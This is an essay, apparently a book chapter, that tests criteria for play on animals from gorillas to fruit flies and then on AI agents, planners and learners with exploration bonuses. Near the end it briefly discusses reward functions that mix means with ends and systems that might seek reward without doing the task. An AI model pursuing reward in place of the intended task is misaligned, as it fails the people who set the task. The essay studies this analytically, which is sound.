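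Cordoni and colleagues also used an index of how one-sided a session is. For two gorillas, A and B, they first add A's offensive acts to B's defensive ones, since both show A with the upper hand. Call this total x, and the corresponding total for B y. If n is the number of all acts, including neutral ones such as somersaults, then

play asymmetry index = (x − y) / n

Suppose A attacks playfully six times and B shields herself twice, so x is 8. B attacks four times and A shields himself once, so y is 5. With seven neutral acts, n is 20 and the index is (8 − 5)/20 = 0.15, close to an even match. An index of +1 would mean that A had the advantage throughout, and −1 that B did.

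A low score fits with role reversal and self-handicapping, but an even fight between serious rivals would also score near zero. A father who lets an infant climb all over him may be playing even though the session is very lopsided. The index therefore describes the form of a session but does not show whether it is play. The researchers also calculated the index for aggression, to compare it with play.

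### Play signals

Animals that play-fight risk a partner taking the attack seriously. Many monkeys and apes reduce this risk with a facial expression called the play face, which the Dutch primatologist Jan van Hooff studied closely. A playful gorilla opens its mouth and shows only its lower teeth, whereas a frightened one pulls back its lips and the corners of its mouth. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson summed up the message of such signals as "this is play". Ethologists call them metasignals, or signals about how to interpret other signals.

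Bruner and colleagues describe Stephen Miller's analysis of films of young baboons in East Africa. When one baboon invited another to play-fight and the other missed the signal, a real and skilful fight broke out. When both noticed the signal, they performed a clownish imitation of a fight. The young baboons evidently knew how to fight properly, so their play was not just clumsy fighting by animals too young to do better. The example also shows that a play signal is good evidence of play because it changes what happens next.

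*Play in Elephants* would add communication of this kind to the criteria for social play. This seems reasonable for wrestling monkeys, but play in general can't require it, since a kitten alone with a ball has nobody to signal to.

### Are the cats playing or fighting?

Cats are harder to judge than monkeys. Gajdoš Kmecová and colleagues found no scientific observations establishing that domestic cats have a play face, though people often say they do. A raised tail signals friendliness between cats, but nobody has properly tested whether it marks play. Some studies of cat play defined "play" as "play", and one of the earliest relied mainly on the observers' intuition. The researchers admitted that they might have scored some serious encounters between older kittens as playful.

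Gajdoš-Kmecová, Peťková and colleagues (2023), in *An ethological analysis of close-contact inter-cat interactions determining if cats are playing*, studied videos of 105 pairs of cats from owners and YouTube. They recorded how often and for how long each cat stayed still, wrestled, chased or fled, made sounds, did something else directed at the other cat, or did something unrelated to it. They then grouped the 210 cats statistically, using only these measurements. Separately, four specialists, all among the paper's authors, watched the videos and labelled 59 pairs playful, 30 agonistic (hostile or defensive) and 16 intermediate.

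The two methods agreed reasonably well. One statistical group consisted of cats that wrestled a lot and made little noise, and 83 per cent of them came from pairs that the specialists had called playful. Cats in another group were noisy and spent long periods motionless, and 63 per cent of them came from agonistic pairs. Making noise was by far the clearest sign of hostility, and chasing also tended to indicate it. Wrestling, which looks most like a fight to many owners, tended to indicate play, though too uncertainly for the researchers to rely on it alone. They point out that cats in a real dispute mostly avoid prolonged contact and threaten each other from a short distance.

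The intermediate pairs matter most for judging play. In some of them, one cat patted the other and was hissed at, or chased the other and was not chased back. The researchers suggest that one cat wanted to keep playing and the other didn't. Gajdoš Kmecová and colleagues had argued earlier that a cat stalking another's tail may be playing with it as an object while the other cat isn't playing. In such cases, classifying the whole interaction as play or not play would be wrong about one of the cats.

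The agreement between the statistics and the specialists is weaker evidence because nobody has an independent way of knowing which cats were playing. The specialists presumably noticed the noise and the wrestling too, so the statistics may partly have recovered the cues the specialists used. The study also left out ear and tail movements, which could contain the signals researchers have been looking for. Still, the specialists' disagreements were fairly mild. The researchers dropped four pairs because opinions were split, but none of those splits was between playful and agonistic.

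### Varied return and rigid repetition

Play tends to recur. If a cat jumps sideways once, an observer can't tell whether it was playing, had slipped or had seen a fly. But stereotypy is also repetitive, as when a caged animal paces the same path for hours.

An observer can measure how varied or rigid repetition is. Cordoni and colleagues recorded each play session as a sequence of acts and compared sequences by their Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Turning "bite, pat, roll, run" into "bite, roll, run, pat" takes two steps, removing the pat and adding it at the end. An animal that paces the same route would produce distances close to zero, while one that twitched at random would produce large ones. Play should fall in between, with a recognisable core that recurs and details that change. The measure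 doesn't set the boundaries between these categories, so an observer still has to compare the animal with known cases.

Variation over days is different from variation within a session. Eisenbeiser and colleagues bought eight tiger barbs and shone lasers into their tank several times a day. After about two weeks the fish were less interested, which the researchers took as evidence that chasing the lasers was not a stereotypy. The decline does suggest that the fish weren't compelled to chase, but it doesn't show that they varied the chase while it lasted. Fish that were only reacting to something new would also lose interest as it became familiar.

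Playful activity can also become rigid. The same paper cites research by Kogan and Grigg that links laser play in cats to a higher risk of abnormal repetitive behaviour. A cat that searches the same patch of wall every evening for a laser dot that isn't there may have started by chasing the dot in play.

### Three octopuses and a floating cap

*Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses, Octopus bimaculoides* (Jarmoluk and Pelled, 2025) is short enough to take through all three checks. The researchers kept nine wild-caught adults in separate tanks for about three months on average. To give the octopuses something to do, they offered shrimp in a test tube, which was open at first and then had a loose cap that they tightened a little at each feeding. Only three octopuses learned to unscrew the cap, and the researchers never gave it to the others, so only those three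 had a chance to play with it.

After eating, all three sometimes let the cap float up into the current of the tank, reached out to catch it as it drifted past, pulled it in and let it go again. Cameras recorded movement in the tanks around the clock. The researchers scored the behaviour on a scale adapted from earlier work on common octopuses:

| Level | What the octopus does |
|---|---|
| 0 | holds the object near its mouth |
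| 1 | explores it with its arms |
| 2 | releases and grasps it once |
| 3 ("play-like") | releases and grasps it 2 to 5 times in succession |
| 4 ("play") | does so more than 5 times in succession |

All three reached level 4. The researchers saw one play once, another twice and the third five times. None of the nine played with the test tube itself, although it floated in much the same way.

The case for incomplete function is fairly good. An octopus normally grabs a drifting object to eat it, and these octopuses ate live prey as soon as they caught it. But the cap was inedible, and the shrimp was already gone. However, weeks of training had taught these animals that handling the cap leads to food, so perhaps they were still foraging in a way that no longer worked. The study could have helped to separate these explanations by giving them the cap on days without shrimp, or by giving an identical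 cap to octopuses that had never found food behind one, but it did neither.

The form is more convincing. Hunters don't normally release their prey and catch it again, since they would be likely to lose it. The octopus also grabs an unusual target and skips the last step, eating. Mistaken foraging doesn't easily explain this, because a foraging octopus would have no reason to keep releasing the cap.

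The scale measures repetition by counting how many times the octopus releases and grasps the cap, not whether it varies the action, so a captive animal with a rigid habit of grabbing and releasing would also score 4. The paper does give some evidence of variation, since the octopuses used different arms and sometimes held on to the cap for a few minutes before continuing. The case for varied repetition is reasonable for the octopus that played on five occasions over four months, but it rests on a single session for the one that played once.

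On this evidence, the three animals were probably playing with the cap, but we can infer little about how common such play is. A rate of three out of nine would be misleading because six never had the cap, as would three out of three, because those three were already unusual in having learned to open the tube. The playful animals also tended to be active by day and to approach their keepers. Jarmoluk and Pelled therefore call their evidence preliminary and ask for a controlled experiment.

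### Exploring an object and playing with it

Another explanation for much apparent play is exploration, in which the animal is finding out about something new. Exploration shares several features with play, including the lack of any immediate result such as food. The psychologist Corinne Hutt separated the two in an experiment published in 1966, and Bruner and colleagues reprint her report of it.

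Hutt built a red metal box on brass legs, with a lever that ended in a blue wooden ball. Moving the lever turned four counters, and in some versions it also rang a bell or sounded a buzzer. Thirty nursery-school children aged three to five first got used to a room with five familiar toys. Each child then had six ten-minute sessions in the same room with the box added, usually two days apart, while an observer noted what the child was doing every ten seconds.

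The children handled the box less from session to session if it made no sound, but if it did, they moved the lever more and more until the fifth session. Hutt separated the time they spent inspecting the box from the time they spent on other activities with it, and found that inspection fell steadily with the noisy box too. Counting only lever movements might therefore have wrongly suggested that the noisy box kept the children curious for longer. Other activities had replaced inspection. For example, children ran round the room with a toy truck and rang the bell on every lap, leaned on the lever to keep the bell ringing while they looked at something else, or used the box as a seat or a bridge.

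The children looked at what they were handling and seemed to concentrate while exploring, but relaxed and often looked elsewhere once they were playing. Hutt described this as a change of question, from "what does this object do?" to "what can I do with this object?" A child who came across a new feature during a game would go back to investigating. One boy started a game so early that he never found the buzzer, which suggests that playing isn't always a good way to learn about an object. *Exploring a Novel Object by Preschool Children* describes later studies with Hutt's box that confirmed the usual sequence from exploring to playing.

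Hutt admitted that exploration and play are hard to separate in infants, for whom nearly everything is new. Eisenbeiser and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that a response to novelty can be a key part of play, as when a child gets a new toy. That may be true of how people use the word, but Hutt's distinction gives an observer something to look for. Exploration is enough to explain an animal's interest in an object if that interest only declines as the object becomes familiar, but it explains less if the animal starts doing new things with the object after it has stopped inspecting it.

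By this standard the tiger barbs were probably exploring, since their interest faded and nothing took its place. The octopuses fit the second pattern better, because they had handled the cap at many feedings and were unlikely to learn much more by releasing it a sixth time. But the study doesn't report how their handling of the cap changed over the weeks, and applying Hutt's method would require that information.

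### The same checks on software

All three checks need a serious version of the behaviour for comparison. For a cat, this is hunting or fighting, and evolution has determined what these normally achieve. An artefact's function depends on which purpose one considers. For example, a practice game that a chess program plays against itself can be judged by three purposes. The task in chess is to beat an opponent, and the program has beaten only itself, so the function looks incomplete. Within the training run, the game is meant to produce results that the algorithm can use to adjust the program's settings, and it does this completely. The designer wants a stronger program, and one game contributes a tiny amount to that, with most of the benefit still to come.

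An observer can't avoid the problem by always choosing the designer's aim, because the resulting behaviour may have little to do with it. In "Taboo or Toy?", a chapter of the collection by Bruner and colleagues, researchers put electrified grids on climbing poles to see whether groups of monkeys would develop a tradition of avoiding them. The young macaques instead treated the grids as toys. They slapped them, bit the insulation, jumped over them and eventually tore them apart. Software can also do things its designers never intended. An observer should therefore name the purpose before applying the check and say whether another choice would change the result.

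It is as easy to overlook a behaviour's function in software as in cats. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner spins twice before it starts. This may look playful to its owner because it picks up no dust, but according to the manual the robot is calibrating its sensors. A language-model agent that keeps tidying a file after finishing its task may also seem to be amusing itself, when in fact its training rewarded tidy files. Engineers have an advantage over people who study octopuses, since they can often check the code or the training records. But those records may not explain a particular habit of a large trained model, so a habit with no known function may still have one.

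Form raises a different problem, because random movements can look like play. Reinforcement learning systems often try random actions so that they don't settle too early on one way of doing things. A robot arm trained like this may swing too far, stop halfway or approach a cup from an odd angle. Exaggeration, unfinished sequences and awkwardness all appear on Burghardt's list, but here a random number generator produced them. A play-fighting monkey, by contrast, leaves out the damaging bite in particular, and keeps leaving it out for as long as its partner is playing too. One could test the arm by turning off the randomness. If the odd movements vanish, they were noise. If the arm regularly made a different and recognisable version of the movement in some situations but not others, that would at least need an explanation other than noise.

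A language model can produce many of the outward signs of play. It can write a solemn contract for the sale of the moon, or add "just kidding" to an insult. These are weak evidence of play, like the rest of its fluent English. A better test, suggested by the baboons, is whether the signal changes what follows. If an agent in a simulated world announces a pretend fight and then deals full damage, it has only produced the words. If it regularly holds back after the signal and not otherwise, it has modified its fighting, though it may still have copied the pattern from human examples or followed an instruction.

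Language models also sometimes get stuck writing the same sentence again and again, which is a clear case of repetition without play. Once the text is full of one sentence, that sentence becomes a likely continuation. The output achieves nothing, but it doesn't vary, so it fails the check as a stereotypy would. Developers can often break the loop by making the choice of words more random. This adds variation, but not the kind play requires, because the text then drifts without returning to anything.

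Suppose instead that an agent with drawing tools makes a spiral, leaves it for other work, then comes back and makes one out of squares, and later one that spells a word. The log would show a recurring core with variations, which an observer could measure by comparing sequences of commands, much as Cordoni and colleagues compared sequences of gorillas' behaviour. The observer would also need to look for Hutt's change of question. An agent that runs a new tool once with every setting is finding out what the tool does. If it already knows what the settings do and combines them in ways that its task doesn't need, its behaviour looks more like the play of the child with the truck and the bell.

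## Is it freely started, in a relaxed setting?

The neurobiologist Wolf Huetteroth once watched a duck float down a fast river until it was nearly out of sight, then fly back upstream and float down again, over and over. According to the journalist Christie Wilcox, he never stopped wondering why. The return flights are evidence that the duck started each new ride freely, since the current could only carry it downstream.

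The remaining two of Burghardt's five criteria are that the behaviour is voluntary and that the animal is relaxed. His broad sense of "voluntary" covers almost anything short of a reflex, so a useful test has to be stricter. Researchers can test an animal without asking it anything by giving it something else to do, making sure the original activity brings no food or other reward, and seeing whether the animal returns to it.

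### Bumblebees and wooden balls

In *Do bumble bees play?*, Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) tested bumblebees in this way. The idea came from an earlier experiment in which the team trained bees to roll balls for a reward. Between sessions, the researchers left balls in the tunnel between the hive and the food, and noticed that bees often walked over the balls and rolled them, although there was enough room to go round.

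In the first of the new experiments, an open path led through an arena to a feeding area where sugar solution and pollen never ran out. Nine wooden balls that could roll lay on one side of the path, and nine that the researchers had stuck to the floor lay on the other. A bee that only wanted food could walk straight past the balls. The researchers opened the arena for three hours a day over 18 days. To exclude accidental bumps, they counted a roll only if the bee approached the ball facing it, got on top and turned it for at least 0.4 seconds.

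The 45 bees rolled balls 910 times in total, and individual bees did so between 1 and 117 times. After finding the food, 37 of the 45 still rolled balls on at least one further day. Before their first roll, the bees entered the side with loose balls 118 times and the side with fixed balls 99 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Afterwards, they entered the loose side 1,467 times and the fixed side 952 times. The balls on both sides were the same size and colours, so the bees probably preferred the loose ones because they moved.

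The team also checked whether the bees were rolling balls for some other purpose. Bees looking for food extend their tongues or bite, but none did either to a ball. Bumblebees clear rubbish from their nests, but these bees rolled balls in all directions, sometimes towards the path, and carried on after reaching a wall. Males rolled balls 330 times, but the researchers saw only 16 mating attempts, all with female bees, so the males probably weren't mistaking the balls for mates.

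Novelty was harder to exclude, because rolling increased for a few days and then declined, as it might if the bees were getting used to a new object. The researchers therefore gave balls to two groups of bees, one at most three days old and the other at least ten days old. The balls were equally new to both groups, but the young bees averaged 11 rolls each and the older ones 4. Age evidently mattered, as it does in the play of many young mammals.

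A further experiment tested whether bees would seek out a place where they had rolled balls. Forty-two females passed through a coloured chamber on their way to food, and the researchers alternated between a blue chamber and a yellow one every 20 minutes. Half the bees found balls only in the yellow chamber, and half only in the blue. After two days, each bee chose between the two colours with no balls in either chamber. The bees clearly preferred yellow, but their choice also depended on which chamber had held the balls. Chance alone would produce an effect this strong in about 3 per cent of such experiments.

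The bees' choice of chamber is better evidence than the rolling alone, because a bee choosing between empty chambers can't simply be reacting to a ball in front of it. But during training one chamber held balls and the other was empty, so the bees may have liked having objects to climb on, whether or not the objects rolled. A group trained with fixed balls would have helped to separate these explanations. The first experiment partly makes up for the lack of such a group, since its bees preferred loose balls to fixed ones.

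The bees' main alternatives to rolling balls were to eat, walk about or go home, so it's unclear how free their choice was. Galpayage Dona and colleagues concede that the bees may have rolled the balls because the laboratory offered too little stimulation. That wouldn't make the rolling involuntary. Children who play cards because it's raining are still playing, and Burghardt's criteria allow for boredom. But it does mean we can learn little from the experiment about how often wild bumblebees would do anything similar.

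### Flies on a carousel

Huetteroth later built something like the duck's river for fruit flies. In *Play-like behavior exhibited by the vinegar fly Drosophila melanogaster* (2025), Triphan, Ferreira and Huetteroth gave flies access to a small spinning platform called a carousel. Northumbria University reports that the researchers used several carousels and analysed about seven years of film. They needed that much because they had to wait for the flies to act, whereas in most fly experiments researchers do something to the flies.

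A wandering fly will sometimes end up on the carousel by chance, so the team had to separate deliberate visits from accidental ones. The glass dome was too low for the flies to fly onto the carousel, and Ferreira explains in a press release from Leipzig University (2025) that the researchers could tell a fly that walked on from one that jumped on in an uncoordinated way. Accidental visits were unusual among the flies that the team describes as playing.

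Some flies avoided the carousel, while others repeatedly made long visits to it. The flies' returns are stronger evidence of choice than the length of their visits, since a fly that steps on by choice might stay because the spinning disorients it. The avoidance is also useful evidence because it shows that flies could keep away.

In any large group of flies, however, a few would visit often by luck, so picking those out afterwards wouldn't show that they were enthusiasts. If the same flies keep visiting, luck is a less likely explanation. An earlier version of the study, Triphan and Huetteroth's *Seeking voluntary passive movement in flies is play-like behavior*, describes the flies' behaviour as idiosyncratic, meaning that each fly had its own pattern. That suggests lasting differences between individuals.

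The carousel offers no food or mate, and riding it isn't obviously practice for anything. Triphan and colleagues write that nobody has a convincing explanation of what any animal gains from letting itself be moved. They propose that being moved by an outside force helps a fly learn which sensations come from its own movements. Their laboratory also plans to test whether males with carousel experience compete better for mates, according to its Leipzig University page, *voluntary passive movement and its ethological relevance*. The result would be evidence about the behaviour's evolved function, but not about the flies' motive.

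### Otters that juggle when they are hungry

Both insect teams tried to keep their animals free of stress, which for the bees included a constant supply of food. Otters are a difficult case for the rule that an animal must be relaxed to play. Many lie on their backs and pass a stone rapidly between their forepaws and sometimes their mouths. In *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters*, Allison, Reed and colleagues (2020) studied this habit in 50 captive otters at three British sites. Forty-four were Asian small-clawed otters, which have to get crabs and shellfish out of their shells, and six were smooth-coated otters, which mostly eat fish.

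The researchers recorded what each otter was doing every three minutes, for about 12 hours per animal. They counted an otter as hungry once two hours had passed since its last feed, which is about how long food takes to pass through an otter. The otters juggled more when hungry, the opposite of what we would expect if juggling is play and play requires a well-fed animal. The researchers saw the median otter juggling 4.5 times when hungry and once when full. Using a statistical model that adjusts for how often they looked in each condition, they estimated that otters juggled about one and a half times as often when hungry as when full.

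In camera footage from one zoo's den, however, adults juggled about as often when hungry (17 of 383 clips, or 4.4 per cent) as when full (8 of 173, or 4.6 per cent). The footage didn't show which otter was which, so a few otters may have done most of the juggling. The effect of hunger is therefore less certain than the outdoor figures suggest.

One explanation is that juggling is misdirected foraging, in which a hungry otter handles a stone as it would a crab. Another is that juggling is practice that keeps an otter good at extracting food. To test whether jugglers had this skill, Allison and colleagues hid minced meat in screw-top bottles, slit tennis balls and pairs of toy bricks. Frequent jugglers were neither more successful nor faster than other otters. This counts against the practice theory, but not decisively. Many of the older otters had arthritis, and an otter with nimble paws may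 still not understand how a bottle opens.

Among otters aged 11 or younger, juggling declined with age. Those over 11 juggled more overall than the younger group, but the increase with age within the older group was too small to distinguish from chance. All the small-clawed otters at one park were over 11, and all those at the other two sites were 11 or younger, so some of the difference between the groups may be due to the park rather than age. The researchers suggest that the old otters had time and energy to spare because they weren't raising young. The den camera footage fits this idea, since adults juggled in 3 per cent of clips with pups and 8 per cent of clips without them.

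Hungry otters may not be relaxed, but some evidence counts against ruling out their juggling as play. A few smooth-coated otters, given the puzzles about an hour before a meal, broke one open and kept handling the empty container instead of eating the minced meat. Misdirected foraging doesn't easily explain this, though the otters may not have liked the meat. An earlier study also found that the movements in juggling vary. Allison and colleagues take this as a sign that juggling is not strictly a stereotypy, but they leave open the possibility that it is one.

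Time since the last meal is also a poor measure of whether an animal is relaxed. A zoo otter that ate two hours ago and will soon eat again is probably slightly hungry and expecting food, but not in serious need. Burghardt's criterion excludes serious stress and strong competing urges, and mild hunger need not involve either. A full otter may juggle less simply because it is sleepy. Researchers could check this by comparing the share of waking time otters spend juggling before and after meals. Allison and colleagues suggest feeding otters at random times, which would show whether they juggle because they expect to be fed.

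Other animals mostly fit the rule better. Allison and colleagues cite an experiment in which wild meerkat pups played more when researchers gave them extra food. Japanese macaques, which also handle stones for no obvious reason, did so more when people fed them and less in bad weather and after veterinary procedures. In young mink, however, hunger didn't seem to drive play with objects.

These comparisons work only if biologists can identify play without assuming that the animal is relaxed. If they count behaviour as play only when the animal is relaxed, they can't find out whether stress reduces play. It is safer to identify a likely case by the other four criteria and then test how stress affects it. On that approach, the otter evidence makes juggling a less certain case of play, but it doesn't show that relaxation is irrelevant.

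### Being started, being told what to do and being told to keep going

A language model does nothing until software gives it text. If voluntary behaviour had to begin without an outside cause, no language model could pass the test, and the failure would only reflect how computers work. The bees would also have trouble passing, since researchers put the balls in the arena and decided when to open it.

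School break is a better comparison. A bell starts it, but the children are still free to play. If a teacher tells them all to play rounders, she has chosen the activity for them, though some may come to enjoy it for itself. If she sends every child who comes inside back out, an hour in the playground no longer shows that a child wanted to be there.

Harvard University describes research by Kenichi Iwasaki and colleagues in which experimenters first guided fruit flies to a ball. Through repeated contact, the flies came to prefer it. The guidance explains their first visit, but not the preference they developed afterwards.

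The same questions apply to an AI agent. A user's prompt starts it and usually gives it a task. Even without a task, the software around it may send new input whenever it finishes, such as the "continue" message in the island experiment discussed later, and the model then has to write something. The amount of activity therefore doesn't show whether the model would have continued without that input, although its choice of subject may still be informative.

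*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) examines agents with more freedom to choose. A person can give the agent prompts and feedback, but the agent sets its own task. Its software and its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives to a model, still limit its choices. An example from the paper is an instruction to maximise "long-term creative impact". This leaves the subject open but is still an assignment, so an agent that writes poems in response may be doing as it was told.

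An agent can play within limits, as a kitten does even though it can't choose to fly and evolution has shaped what it likes to chase. Whether the activity is freely started depends on how narrowly the limits specify it and whether the agent can decline it.

### Language models without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) observed six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google. The system prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each model had three runs of ten cycles. It could store notes that carried over between cycles and send messages to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. The model versions dated from April to August 2025, and newer ones have since followed.

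In seven runs, the agents gave themselves projects. One agent running OpenAI's o3 recalled what it knew about ant colonies, invented an algorithm based on scent marks that repel ants, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it traced the code step by step and found four bugs. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. One running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, got it wrong and planned a better experiment. In the other seven runs, the agents wrote philosophy about their own nature.

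The model largely determined the result. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data and design, including a bias in the OpenAI models towards completing tasks. He set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, at 0.2 or lower for all six models. At that setting, three runs from the same prompt should resemble one another anyway, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a stable tendency than it looks.

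The o3 agent had some freedom over what to do, since it chose ant colonies itself. But the system prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", instructed it to choose what to explore, and ended with "Enjoy!" A model trained to follow instructions could treat this as a task. The operator sometimes added to these instructions. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent can investigate whatever interests it.

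The agents also had no way to stop. As soon as one finished a response, the software started it again, with its last message as input. That message normally contained a plan, so an agent that returned to its ants was partly following a note it had written to itself. This makes the return much weaker evidence than a bee's detour to a ball. The agents also had little else to do, since they could only write, use their memory and message the operator.

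| | Who starts it | Who chooses the activity | What keeps it going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bees in the arena | researchers, by opening it | the bee | the bee, which can walk past the balls |
| Agent with an ordinary task | the user | the user | the task, until it is finished |
| Szeider's agents | the researcher | the model, under an instruction to explore | software that restarts the agent |

Asking the models wouldn't have settled the matter. Szeider had all six rate every run for signs of experience, from 1 for none to 10 for something like a mature human's. The same run could score anywhere from 1 to 9, depending on the rater. An agent's report that it enjoyed its project would be no more reliable.

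The bee experiments suggest a better design. The prompt would list several activities without recommending any, and leave out words such as "explore" and "enjoy". The agent could end the session permanently with one command, with no reminder or penalty. If it could stop but went back to drawing spirals, that would be some evidence that it chose to draw them.

Researchers could also copy the choice between coloured chambers. An agent would visit two folders with meaningless names, one containing drawing tools and the other containing equally large files that it can only read, and keep a record of what it found in each. Later the researchers would empty both folders and see which one it opens first. Models may favour a name or whatever comes first on a list, much as the bees favoured yellow, so half the runs should swap the folders' original contents. A consistent preference for the drawing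 folder wouldn't have come from the prompt, but it would still need an explanation, since training may have taught the model to look for tools.

### When "relaxed" means nothing

Szeider's agents had no deadline or competing task and weren't hungry, so they seem to meet the relaxed criterion easily. A pocket calculator also meets it, because it can't be hungry or frightened. The criterion is informative about an animal because the animal could have failed it. If a kitten that bats a ball after a meal had been starving, it would probably have looked for food instead.

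Even bees can fail to meet the criterion of being relaxed. According to the review *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, bees respond more cautiously to ambiguous signals after a simulated predator attack. Some critics attribute such results to changes in motivation instead of emotion, but on either account the bee's condition affects its behaviour. If nothing could put a system into a comparable condition, calling it relaxed adds no evidence that it is playing.

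The criterion can still do some work if it refers to urgent demands instead of feelings. An agent may have a deadline, a small budget or a user waiting for an answer, whether or not it can feel stressed. An observer can then ask whether the behaviour gives way to these demands and comes back when they end. This test has four steps:

1. Let the agent work without a task, and record how much of its activity consists of the behaviour in question.
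2. Introduce one demand at a time: a deadline, an assigned task, or a limit on compute, the processing that the agent can use.
3. Remove the demand without mentioning the behaviour.
4. See whether the behaviour returns, and repeat the whole sequence several times.

Suppose the agent that draws spirals uses 15 per cent of its commands for spirals in a free session, 2 per cent under a deadline, and 13 per cent once the deadline has passed. Play should decrease under pressure and return afterwards, as the spirals did. If the same agent also uses about 15 per cent of its commands to tidy its files throughout, the tidying looks more like a fixed habit.

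Percentages matter here because an agent with a smaller budget does less of everything, just as sleepy otters do. The demands also have to be real. A model is trained on many descriptions of people in a hurry, and it may write like one of them if the prompt merely mentions a deadline. It would be better to actually end the session at a set time, or to deduct each command from a budget that the agent needs for its task.

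An assigned task creates another problem, because an obedient agent will drop its spirals simply to follow instructions. The researchers could set a short task that leaves plenty of spare time, and tell the agent it may use that time as it likes. They would then look at what it does in the spare time, and whether it returns to spirals after the task without a reminder. They should also repeat some sessions with the agent's notes about spirals removed. If the spirals return only when a note tells the agent to resume them, the note better explains their return.

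Some results of this test can count against play. Behaviour that continues unchanged under every demand may be a trained habit. Behaviour that disappears and never returns may have been a reaction to something new, like the tiger barbs' interest in the laser. Behaviour that increases under pressure is harder to interpret, since the otters did more of something that may still be play when under a mild demand. Researchers would then need to check whether the behaviour helps the agent meet the demand.

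A behaviour can meet this criterion without being play. Many laptops run backups when idle, pause them when someone opens a large program and resume them when it closes. These backups give way to urgent demands as reliably as a kitten's play does, but they fully achieve their ordinary purpose each time they run, so they fail the criterion of incomplete function.

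## Judging scheduled exploration and practice in AI systems

Much of the AI behaviour that looks like play is scheduled work, like a laptop backup. A robot pokes at unfamiliar objects, or a chess program plays itself all night, because a designer or a planning program has set aside time for this to improve later performance. The case for calling such behaviour play is weak, but how weak depends on how each system works.

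### A planner that tries things to find out

Suppose a planner chooses between two options in each of ten rounds. The safe option gives 0.5 points a round. The unknown option either gives 1 point every round, with probability 0.4, or never gives any. The planner is given these probabilities, and a single try of the unknown option would reveal which kind it is. The planner calculates the average total for each plan and follows the plan with the highest.

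If it never tries the unknown option, it earns 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 points. If it tries the option once and then keeps whichever is better, the first round is worth 0.4 on average. The other nine rounds bring 9 points if the option pays and 4.5 if it doesn't, so the average total is

0.4 + (0.4 × 9) + (0.6 × 4.5) = 6.7

The planner therefore tries the unknown option, even though this earns 0.1 points less on average than the safe option in the first round. With two rounds left, trying it is still slightly better, at 1.1 points against 1.0. With one round left, the planner takes the safe option. Trying the unknown one would average only 0.4 points against 0.5, because there is no later round in which the planner could use what it learned.

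The planner leaves a reliable source of points to try something new when it has plenty of time, and it stops when time runs out, much as people stop playing to meet a deadline. The calculation explains both choices without assuming any interest in the unknown option itself, though an observer who saw only the choices might find them playful.

The skip test confirms this. Suppose someone truthfully tells the planner, before the first round, whether the unknown option yields points. The planner then earns 10 points if it does and 5 if it doesn't, or 7.0 on average. This is 0.3 points more than it averages by trying the option to find out, because a try has a 60 per cent chance of wasting a round worth 0.5 points. The planner would therefore give up as much as 0.3 points to be told rather than have to try.

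If the planner learns that the option is empty, it never chooses that option. If it learns that the option gives points, it chooses it every round, but to collect points rather than to explore. Either way, the planner stops exploring once it has the information, so its exploration fails the skip test.

The planner's exploration doesn't look much like play either. It tries the option only once, and that try is the same action as any later choice of the option. If the payouts were irregular, the planner might need several tries, which could look like an animal returning to a toy, but it would stop exploring when another try was unlikely to change its decision. By contrast, many of the children in Hutt's experiment began playing with the bell after they had found out how to ring it.

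### Paying a learner to explore

Most learning systems don't know the odds in advance, and in some tasks the reward is so rare that a system acting at random may never come across it. Engineers often deal with this by adding an exploration bonus:

reward = task reward + weight × novelty

A novelty score is high for a situation the system hasn't met and falls as the system returns to it. Another version scores prediction error, the gap between what the system predicted and what happened. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) class both as knowledge-based intrinsic motivation. In this literature, "intrinsic motivation" can mean just a number the software calculates, so the term doesn't show that a system has the kind of motive psychologists look for in children.

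In the two-option example, let novelty be 1 for an untried option and 0 afterwards, and let the weight be 0.2. In the last round, trying the unknown option is worth 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 points, against 0.5 for the safe one. A learner that adds up expected reward will try the unknown option even though it can never use what it finds out. This looks much more like curiosity for its own sake than anything the planner did.

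It also reduces task reward by 0.1 points on average. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's ends with the means to those ends. Engineers do this deliberately when they add an exploration bonus. They want the task done, and they reward exploration because it usually helps.

Whether the learner passes the skip test depends on what we give it in advance. Suppose we give it the information that the new option certainly pays 0.4. A learner without a bonus ignores that option because the safe one pays 0.5. A learner with the novelty bonus still tries it once, because hearing about an option doesn't count as trying it. If the bonus is instead for prediction error, a learner that already predicts the payoff correctly gets no bonus, so it stays with the safe option.

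Now suppose we also give the learner the 0.2 points in advance and stop awarding them for novelty. The new option is then worth 0.4 against 0.5, so the exploration stops. Ines would also stop playing chess if we took away her enjoyment of it, but on Reimer's account that enjoyment consisted in being absorbed in the game, so nobody could give it to her separately. A programmer can add 0.2 to the learner's total whether or not it has tried anything new. For a learner that calculates in this way, the bonus is more like Marta's £200.

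### Is the bonus what the learner is after?

Many trained systems don't calculate expected reward when they act, because reward only shaped them during training. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that we shouldn't assume such systems seek reward.

Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot's network led to that result, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Thoughts about the button didn't lead to the early presses, so training had no such thoughts to strengthen. The robot could later learn exactly what the button does and still have no inclination to press it. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected animals for leaving descendants without producing animals that care mainly about doing so. Similarly, an exploration bonus may have shaped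 a learner's habits without being what the learner now seeks.

The skip test resembles Turner's definition of a "reward optimizer", an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward. People fit this definition in some cases but not others. Turner suspects that most people, unless they were really hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating a pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure.

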